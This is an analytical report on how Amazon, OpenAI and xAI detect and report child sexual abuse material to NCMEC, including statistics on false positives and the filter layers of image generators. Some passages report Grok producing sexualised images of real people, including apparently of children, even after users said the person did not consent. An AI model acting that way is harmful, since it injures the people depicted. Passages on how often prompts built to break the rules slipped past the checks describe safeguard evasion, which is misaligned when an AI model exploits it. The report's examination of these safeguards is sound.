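In 2024, Amazon set up a separate NCMEC account, Amazon AI Services, to report material it found in data for AI projects. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the account sent 30,759 reports that year, about 84 a day, and 380,000 in the first half of 2025, more than 2,000 a day. The daily rate nearly doubled in the second half. The increase probably had more to do with how much data Amazon was scanning than with how much CSAM was on the web.

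Amazon also chose to match images loosely. "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning", a spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2026, adding that this produced many false positives. The tool presumably used perceptual hashes, since cryptographic hashes have no threshold to loosen. A looser threshold finds copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also flags more unrelated pictures. The full investigation appears in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*.

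Reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the matches as CSAM and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. The tool made about 250 mistakes for every correct match, although the technique can be right about 99% of the time with a strict setting. It still rarely made a mistake on any given picture. If Amazon scanned two billion items, for example, the tool wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, but known CSAM was far rarer than that.

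NCMEC told the Senate that police could act on "zero reports" from the account in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The reports named no suspect or location, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not include the file or its hash.

Amazon said in January that it lacked the necessary information because the data came from third parties. It could hardly have named a suspect, since nobody had uploaded the pictures to an Amazon service. But a web address would have let NCMEC ask the host to remove a picture. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such requests in 2025, and the material came down after 2.6 days on average. By April 2026 Amazon had found addresses for at least some of the confirmed images, so some of those images may have stayed online months longer than necessary.

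### One checkbox

The CyberTipline form has a single box labelled "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a tick means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. But companies also ticked the box when a user typed a request for CSAM, when someone uploaded a known abuse image with a prompt, or when they found such an image in training data. They could explain why in a free-text field, but did not have to.

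In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 78% of the 485,000. The newspaper added a correction the next day saying the total included attempts to create such images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction didn't describe Amazon's reports either, because they involved neither finished AI images nor attempts to make them.

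That September, NCMEC (2025) put the figure for the same six months slightly lower, at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. It called the increase alarming but did not say what the reports contained. A press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast.

The Bloomberg investigation corrected this in January 2026, when Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The scan looked for copies of known pictures of real victims, so it could not have measured the spread of AI images. On 2 March, Grassley (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, still gave the old total of 440,419 in a letter telling NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing". In the same letter he cited Bloomberg's article in a question about training data.

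### Pfefferkorn's criticism and the replies

Pfefferkorn, who had studied the reporting system at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published. She argued that NCMEC was responsible for its own form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box inconsistently, but had still published totals without a breakdown and left the public to misread them. She asked for separate options to show how AI was involved in each case.

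She also criticised Amazon for knowingly sending hundreds of thousands of reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst". She wrote that a few sentences from the company at the start would have prevented the confusion.

NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting systems over several years, partly to allow more detail. It added that companies decide what to put in a report, so a better form would still depend on their cooperation. Amazon, it said, had chosen to give almost no detail. NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

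Amazon answered similar criticism in a statement to the press, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The company said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, and had kept them in a separate account so they would not dilute its other reports.

The two replies are compatible. NCMEC also says it told Amazon clearly that police could not use the reports, so both organisations knew about that problem well before the public did. They had plenty of opportunity to discuss it, since Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Amazon had also disclosed part of the explanation in its transparency report for 2024, where it said it had reported 30,744 items while checking language-model datasets and the models it hosts. But only Amazon could have known how loose its threshold was, and it seems not to have told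 NCMEC.

If the reporting form had included a box for training data, nobody would have had reason to mistake these reports for reports of AI-generated images, but the total would still have included more than a million false alarms.

### The other 400,000 reports

In March 2026, NCMEC published a breakdown of its 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. After Amazon withdrew its 1,093,671 false positives, NCMEC revised the figures in its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the numbers below are rounded down.

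| What the reports concerned | March 2026 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million | Not listed |
| CSAM that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's 1.1 million reports | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
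| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | **400,000** |

The March categories left about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. The revised version roughly covers that gap with a larger "not enough information" group, so about half of the remaining reports don't show what AI had to do with the case.

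The 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM come closest to what the newspaper headline described, and they make up less than 0.5% of the original total. NCMEC prefers a broader figure of 182,000, which adds the attempts and the 145,000 reports about existing CSAM files. Those 145,000 reports are hard to interpret because NCMEC describes them in one place as people altering or manipulating the files, and in another as people using AI to "engage or alter" them. Someone who uploads an abuse image to an AI tool has revealed that they possess it, which matters to police, but the tool may not have produced anything.

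Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated CSAM. She relied partly on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The breakdown makes that hard to accept. If the 2024 total of 67,000 included Amazon's 30,759 reports, as seems likely, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to 400,000 in a year. McNulty may have been referring only to training data, although 12,000 reports is not a very small number. Some of the rise will reflect more companies looking for abuse, but how much is unknown.

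The number of reports involving AI-generated CSAM that NCMEC sent to police in Georgia also rose, from 14 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*. These numbers are small and come from one state, and NCMEC can send a report to a state's police only if it knows where the offence happened. Better location data would therefore raise the count even if abuse stayed the same. In June 2026 Ossoff (2026) was still asking NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus", the term it uses for all these cases.

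Companies also often fail to label images that really are AI-generated. Since October 2023, the form has let them mark individual files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000. Police therefore relied mainly on NCMEC to tell them whether the child in a picture might not be real.

### The Senate inquiry

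In April 2026 Grassley wrote to Meta, TikTok, Amazon, Snapchat, Discord, xAI, Grindr and Roblox, which together had sent 81% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025. He also published NCMEC's complaints about them, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised in *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included a location, down from 35% in 2024. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on could not be acted on. TikTok and Discord had sent large amounts of material unrelated to child abuse.

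Invoke, the image-generation company that reported thousands of abusive prompts on its servers, was not among the eight, but NCMEC found no usable location in any of Invoke's 2,838 reports for 2025. Monitoring may have helped Invoke block abuse, but it did little to help police find the people responsible.

The law requires these companies to report but doesn't specify what a report must contain, so they had not necessarily broken it. Grassley could still embarrass them into improving, and most promised changes. Amazon (2026) gave the results of its human review in a letter of 22 April and said it had added filters to reduce false positives. Meta (2026) was "disappointed" by NCMEC's account of its reporting, but agreed to add the last known coordinates to Instagram reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Grindr said it would connect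 its systems directly to the CyberTipline.

In August NCMEC told Grassley that all eight had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes:

- Amazon has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and includes the file and its web address.
- Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 old reports with better location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000.
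- Snapchat includes more of the conversation around an incident.
- Meta fixed a fault that had produced about 3,900 duplicate reports.

NCMEC had criticised the same companies in March, so its praise has some credibility. But the committee's summary doesn't include figures for how many more reports police can now use. The committee also credits the inquiry with changes that had partly begun earlier. NCMEC had already seen improvements from Meta and xAI in 2025, and Amazon had been under pressure from the press since January.

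### Different thresholds for discarding and reporting

Amazon's loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning data. Suppose a match has probability *p* of being CSAM. Let *c* be the cost of acting on a harmless picture, and *b* the cost of failing to act on an abusive one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pb*. It is therefore better to act when:

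*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

A developer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless one. If leaving a CSAM image in the data is 1,000 times worse than discarding a harmless picture, the developer should discard any picture with more than about a 0.1% chance of being CSAM. Amazon's matches had an average chance of 0.4%, so under that assumption it made sense to discard them all.

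A mistaken report does more harm than discarding harmless data, because it takes up other people's time and distorts the figures that lawmakers use. If missing a genuine report is only ten times worse than sending a mistaken one, the cutoff rises to about 9%, far above the 0.4% average. These weights are invented, but the cutoff will be higher for reporting than for discarding data whenever a mistake in reporting does more harm relative to a miss.

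Amazon could have met both needs by removing every match from the training data and having people check the removed pictures before reporting any. It already had reviewers confirm each match in Amazon Photos, its storage service. At half a minute per picture, checking all 1.1 million would take about 9,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. Amazon could afford that, and 99.6% of the pictures would not have been CSAM. But the law gave Amazon little reason to do this, because it fines companies for failing to report CSAM but not for making unnecessary reports.

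Nobody was accused because of the false matches, since no Amazon customer had supplied the pictures. If a provider applied the same threshold to pictures its users upload and reported every match automatically, it could send police the names of many innocent people for each offender it found.

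## OpenAI: refusing, detecting and reporting together

Amazon's training data came without names, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, checks pictures and requests from people with accounts. Its reports can therefore identify a suspect, and its mistakes can hurt someone. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. It also tries to stop its models from producing CSAM.

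### The layers

OpenAI removes CSAM and other material that sexually exploits children from its training data, and reports any CSAM it confirms there. Runway, which makes video and image generators, also filters out adult sexual content, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). This is a stronger restriction, because a model can combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children to produce abusive images. OpenAI has pledged to keep adult sexual content separate from pictures of children, but its description of its filtering mentions only abusive material.

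When a user uploads a picture, OpenAI compares it with hashes of known CSAM from Thorn and from its own child safety team. It then runs a classifier to look for abuse images that are not on any hash list. Even a chatbot that never generates images needs these checks, because some users upload abuse images and ask for a written description of them. Checking only generated images would miss these requests, but a match on the upload lets OpenAI refuse the request and report the user.

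A newly generated picture isn't on any hash list, so OpenAI relies on software that analyzes its content. NCMEC now offers a list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM, but it can only catch later copies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a public account of the image generator's safeguards and tests, describes three checks. A classifier reads the request and can refuse it before the generator starts. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, and then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

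Staff look at a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. If they find signs that someone is still abusing a child, they investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report. Another team looks for banned users who have opened new accounts.

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. When someone abuses the models through one of these apps, OpenAI tells the developer and gives it a chance to ban the user. OpenAI also bans developers who let a persistent problem continue. Its *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends sending a fixed code for each user with every request, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without learning their name. Police would probably still need the developer's records to identify that person.

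### How often the picture checks fail

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts it had designed to produce pictures that break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can use other tools before it generates a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
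|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Number that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two modes reach almost the same final figure in different ways. OpenAI trained the thinking model to respond to harmful requests with harmless pictures, so it made far fewer harmful ones. The checks missed a larger share of the harmful pictures it did make, possibly because the model had already avoided the more obvious cases.

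A second check adds little if it misses the same pictures as the first. If the two checks failed independently, the share of pictures that both miss would be the product of their separate miss rates. In standard mode that is 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, which is about 20 pictures, but both checks actually missed 27. In thinking mode the same calculation gives 56, and both missed 58. The two checks therefore miss the same pictures a little more often than independent checks would in standard mode, and about as often in thinking mode, which supports OpenAI's decision to use both.

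These figures cover every kind of prohibited image, including violence, and the system card has no separate result for sexual content involving children. OpenAI mentions additional evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors but gives no numbers. US law makes it illegal to test a model by trying to produce CSAM.

If every attempt had the 0.9% chance of success found in standard mode, a user would need about 340 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one forbidden picture past the checks. Real attempts vary too much for that number to be a prediction. In standard mode, the checks caught about 24 bad pictures for each one they missed, so a company that watches accounts as well as single requests would have many chances to notice someone who kept trying. In thinking mode, they caught only seven for each one missed, so a provider whose model quietly produces something harmless should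 also record what the user asked for.

The system card reports how many bad pictures the checks caught, but not how many harmless requests they refused. An earlier document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), reports both. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model to its other safeguards, the safety score rose from 0.969 to 0.975, while the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.899 to 0.830. The model refused about seven more of every 100 harmless test requests, and unsafe results fell by less than one in 100. Harmless requests are also far more common in ordinary use, so most of the people affected by such a change will have done nothing wrong.

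### A classifier with published results

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for CSAM, which it had trained and tested with help from NCMEC. The classifier estimates whether a picture shows abuse and, separately, whether the abuse may be AI-generated. Vetted organisations can use it for free. Organisations that use it must be able to review what it flags and report it to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software.

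According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on pictures uploaded to its own service, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. This would mainly benefit reviewers and the innocent people whose pictures they would no longer open.

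Results from outside companies show that human review still matters. At fal, which runs generative models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The companies have different users and may have chosen different thresholds, so these figures do not show which used the tool better.

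OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and where it performs badly. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images that showed children labelled as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times its rate for the other groups.

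Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the gap and show improvement, but they credit it for publishing the result. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are fairer. OpenAI's classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and the company had not yet tested it on video.

### Two thresholds for one score

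A classifier's score does not have to lead to a single decision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns both a yes-or-no flag and a numerical score for each category. A developer who uses only the flag accepts OpenAI's threshold. A developer who uses the score can set one threshold for blocking and a higher one for starting the process that may lead to a report. (This particular model checks only text for sexual content involving minors, so it cannot replace a CSAM classifier for pictures.)

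Suppose, using invented numbers, that users upload a million pictures, 100 of them abusive. The company blocks every picture that scores 0.5 or higher and also sends those that score 0.95 or higher to a reviewer.

| Score | Abusive pictures | Innocent pictures | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 997,900 | Allows the picture |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 20 | 1,975 | Blocks it |
| 0.95 or higher | 75 | 25 | Blocks it, has a person review it and reports it if they confirm abuse |

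The low threshold blocks 95 of the 100 abusive pictures and 2,000 innocent ones. That may be acceptable if a mistake only means that someone doesn't get an edited holiday photo. If the company also reported everything it blocked, it would accuse about 21 innocent users for each guilty one, assuming each picture came from a different person. Some of those innocent users could lose their accounts, as the San Francisco father did, or have police search their messages.

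With the higher threshold, three-quarters of the pictures that reach a reviewer are abusive. The reviewer can remove most of the rest and, by opening the file, may save police from having to get a warrant. OpenAI recommends human review before reporting partly for this reason, and warns providers against adding to investigators' work with automated reports they have little confidence in.

The middle row shows the drawback of this arrangement. The company blocks 20 abusive pictures without learning that they are abusive, and any children in them get no help. To find those 20, reviewers would have to open 1,995 pictures, nearly all of them innocent. A company might decide this is worthwhile, especially if it can afford the staff, but each time it lowers the review threshold, it finds fewer new cases and intrudes more on privacy.

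Repeated flags can help find some of the missing cases. Suppose one account in 10,000 uploads only abusive pictures and the rest upload none. One picture in the middle range would then mean about a 1% chance that the account is abusive. A second would raise the chance to about 50% if the classifier's mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. If a parent sends a doctor three pictures of the same rash, all three may get similar scores, and the second and third would add almost no evidence about the parent. A reviewer should look at what the pictures have in common before treating a pattern as evidence.

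### What the report counts measure

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC. The figures for the first half of 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, and the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| First half of the year | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
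|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold, so OpenAI had evidently changed how it grouped material. If it had still put an average of 3.4 pieces in each report, as in the first half of 2024, the content from the first half of 2026 would have produced about 37,000 reports instead of nearly 127,000. The change has less effect on the increase from 2025 to 2026, which was about 69% on either measure.

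In April 2026 OpenAI advised companies to combine related files into one report for each user or incident, so that investigators could see the connections. OpenAI's own reports averaged one piece of content each, which suggests that it had barely begun doing this itself.

The number of reports also can't be used to count offenders. OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or picture, and that the total includes supplementary reports, which add information to earlier ones. "Content" covers requests for CSAM as well as uploaded files, so many of the reports may concern attempts that produced no picture.

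Several other things could have raised the counts without any change in how often people misuse the tools:

- ChatGPT gained more users and more ways to upload pictures.
- OpenAI may have checked more material, or hired more people to review it.
- New products added new places to look. OpenAI's Sora video app came out in September 2025, too late to affect the first two rows.
- Better classifiers find cases that older ones missed.

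People outside OpenAI cannot work out how much each contributed. To estimate the rate of misuse, they would need to know how many uploads and requests OpenAI checked and how many different accounts it reported, but those numbers do not appear beside the totals.

Without Amazon's mistaken reports, NCMEC's total for AI-related cases in the first half of 2025 was roughly 105,000. If OpenAI ticked the "Generative AI" box on all its reports, it accounted for about seven in ten of those cases. A change in how one company reports could therefore look like a national trend.

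Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in all of 2025, according to McDowell. OpenAI sent 145 times as many in the first six months. Runway is a much smaller company with a narrower product, which could account for most of the difference. It also reviews all flagged content by hand and says it reports only "confirmed CSAM content", while OpenAI reports requests too. Runway may therefore block some attempts that OpenAI would report. The low count could mean less abuse, stricter review or weaker detection. Deciding between these would require the number of users and attempts at each company.

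### After a refusal

If a tool only refuses a request, an innocent user loses very little. So does a person who wanted CSAM, and they may try different words or a different tool. OpenAI's 2025 policy was far stricter, with an immediate ban and a report for anyone who tried to upload or generate CSAM.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a step between the two for people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. The software interrupts them with a warning, explains the consequences and directs them to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours, but they can still reach the support service. After repeated violations, it can suspend them for longer, close their account or report them to the authorities. OpenAI's outside advisers included Ó Ciardha, who led the review of harms from AI-generated CSAM, and Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of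 Tasmania. Both had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

The best-known trial of such messages took place on the British version of the pornography site Pornhub. From March 2022 to August 2023, people whose search terms suggested they wanted CSAM saw a warning and a chatbot called reThink. The IWF developed the chatbot with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and the University of Tasmania evaluated it. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times. The evaluators saw no further search for CSAM in 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning, and the number of such searches fell during the trial. Only about 490 clicks led to the charity's website, and about 68 people called or messaged its helpline.

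The trial had no randomly chosen group that saw no warning, so the fall could have had other causes. Some users may have continued their search elsewhere. Researchers in Tasmania had earlier run a randomised experiment with a decoy website that advertised lawful "barely legal" pornography. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter the site. This is better evidence that the message itself changed behaviour, though only for lawful material and a single decision.

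Together, the trials suggest that a warning can stop some people who are still undecided, but that a link to help reaches very few. The link may still be worthwhile, since it costs almost nothing and one person who gets help might otherwise have harmed a child. Neither trial shows what a determined user of an image generator would do. Such a person would learn from a warning that they had been detected, which could frighten them off or make them more careful.

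A 24-hour suspension also suits uncertain evidence better than a permanent ban, because the company can undo most of the damage if it has made a mistake. But a warning alone would be the wrong response even to a first upload of known CSAM, because the company has to report it and a child in the picture may need help.

In cases between those, the company needs to keep enough of a record to recognise a second attempt. OpenAI advises developers to keep records of incidents they report. Keeping records of warnings would also be useful, but the company would then be storing sensitive accusations about people nobody had reported, so it would need to limit who could see them and for how long.

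### Stories, disclosures and private conversations

OpenAI forbids stories and role-play that sexualise children, and bans users who try to create them. It reports these users to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved, such as when someone uploads an abuse image as part of the story. A story with no images may break OpenAI's rules without being CSAM, so OpenAI may ban the user without reporting them.

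But other people use many of the same words. A survivor may describe what happened to them, a novelist may write about a character who was abused, and a worried parent may ask what a child's remark meant. A filter based only on words could refuse all of them. A warning about sexualising children would be much worse for a survivor than an ordinary refusal.

OpenAI uses classifiers that take the context of a conversation into account, which should help with these cases. In November 2026 it also announced that it had joined Anthropic and Google in commissioning guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, produced the guidance. OpenAI already advises developers to tell children in immediate danger how to reach the emergency services, and to direct children whose images are online to services such as Report Remove.

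But software can judge context only by scanning more of the conversation, and people tell chatbots things they would not put on a public website. OpenAI limits human review to flagged conversations and allows only trained staff to see them. Most users' conversations are therefore scanned by software but not read by a person. If a survivor's description of abuse triggers a flag, however, a stranger may read it.

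User information reaches the authorities far more often through OpenAI's reports to NCMEC than through government requests. In the first half of 2026, the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 620 for other data. It sent NCMEC more than 860 reports for every request for content. The accuracy of the company's classifiers and reviewers therefore matters more to most users' privacy than how it responds to court orders.

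No US statute requires a provider to report threats of violence in the way it must report CSAM, so each company sets its own threshold. OpenAI says it may give police a user's data in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but that procedure begins with a formal request from police, who may not know that the user exists. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It considered telling the police but decided not to, because it saw no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not named a target, a method or a time, and that it would set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The looser criteria might catch a similar case, but they will also bring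 police to more people who were only angry, frightened or writing fiction.

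## Grok: sexualised images, user reports and later restrictions

On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can reply to another person's photo and ask the chatbot Grok to change it, and the altered picture appears as a public reply. ChatGPT, by contrast, normally shows a generated picture only to the person who asked for it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI developed Grok and is under the same ownership as X, so one business both makes and publishes the picture. SpaceX, also Musk's, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence that October.

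### From a warning to a restriction

xAI had an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, by the summer of 2025. On 15 August that year, 15 groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked for an investigation into it. At that time the generator was part of a separate app that put some obstacles in the way of using real photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

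In December 2025 xAI brought image editing to X. Use surged on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that people could edit any posted picture with one click. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that after a user had Grok put a bikini on a well-known picture of the actor Ben Affleck, Musk asked it to replace Affleck's head with his own and replied "perfect" to the result.

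Complaints about pictures of women and children soon followed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot wrote that post, so it is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew. X responded through its Safety account, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). At this stage, Grok could still make the pictures that X was threatening to punish users for.

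On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok to paying users. A subscription makes users easier to identify, which may deter some from misuse, but it doesn't change what the model will produce. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the fee "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

The first real restriction on what Grok could make came on 14 January, when X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. xAI also said it had blocked users from generating pictures of people in such clothing "where it's illegal". Virginia alleges that people could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website.

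### The estimate of three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, made the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The researchers used an AI tool to look for photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people. To find those of children, they combined software with a manual check that the person was clearly under 18.

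The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives these results:

| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of anyone | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

If *k* of the *n* sampled images belong to a category and there are *N* images altogether, the estimated total is *Nk*/*n*. The margin of error is proportionally larger for sexualised images of children, because that estimate is based on only 101 sampled images. The usual margin for a count that small is about 2√*k*, or 20 images either way, which puts the total for children between about 19,000 and 28,000. For sexualised images of all kinds, the margin is about 30,000 on an estimate of three million.

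Those margins cover only random sampling error, and the definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The CCDH counted pictures of people in sexual positions or situations and of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph could qualify. The researchers didn't collect the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell whether Grok had undressed someone, whether the person had consented, or whether a real person was involved.

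The New York Times (2026) separately and more cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The CCDH's figure of 65% also counts images of men and children, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither estimate is a count of illegal pictures. The CCDH took steps to avoid opening CSAM, so its figure of 23,000 can't show how many images met the legal definition. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all of them CSAM, which the CCDH did not do. Under US law, a picture of a child in a bikini may or may not be illegal. The 23,000 also isn't comparable to the few thousand AI-generated images that the IWF confirms in a year, because IWF analysts assess each picture against the law.

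A picture can hurt the child in it even if it is lawful. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok turned a selfie a child took before school into a picture of the child in a bikini. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the post was still online on 15 January, as were 29 of the 101 sampled pictures of children. Deleting a post didn't necessarily remove the picture, which remained available to anyone with its direct web address.

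### What tests found after January

The January measures seem to have reduced the number of sexualised pictures on X. A group of attorneys general said so that month but wanted assurances that the change would last, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. Reuters also found in early February that Grok's public account was no longer producing them in such large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

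The chatbot itself was less restricted. When nine Reuters reporters asked it to alter pictures of people, it sometimes produced sexualised versions even after they said the person did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, which adds that Grok did not produce full nudity. A test by nine people can't measure how often Grok failed, but the comparison suggests that refusing such requests was technically feasible.

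For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in about 51,000 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received it. A human reviewer agreed in 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

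Consent was hard to establish. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases, the share is 2.94%. The reviewer's judgment is also somewhat uncertain, because three researchers who labelled a smaller sample sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate or whether a picture showed a real person.

The CCDH's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% are not comparable, because the two studies measured different things. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the user had typed, while Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had asked for an intimate picture and Grok had supplied one. Their study does show that the problem continued on the account X had restricted, for at least two months after the restriction. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they exceeded 6% of image conversations.

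One reason may be that few requests were blunt. Three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of change, and many of these changes would look harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues therefore want safeguards that check the whole conversation, not just the latest request.

### The reports xAI sent

While the company was loosening and then tightening what Grok could make, it was also sending NCMEC a great many reports. The published totals do not all count the same thing:

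| Where the figure appears | Who sent the reports | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's letter to the Senate, 22 April 2026 | xAI | 2025 | More than 135,000 |
| The same letter | xAI | 2026, up to the letter | More than 127,000 |
| xAI's complaint against a user, July 2026 | xAI | 2026, up to the complaint | 73,604 |
| Oregon's complaint, November 2026 | xAI and X Corp. together | December 2025 | 116,850 |
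| The same complaint | xAI and X Corp. together | January 2026 | 220,234 |

Police could initially act on less than 10% of the 135,000 reports from 2025, because the others lacked information that investigators needed. The figure in Oregon's complaint comes from data given to Congress, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

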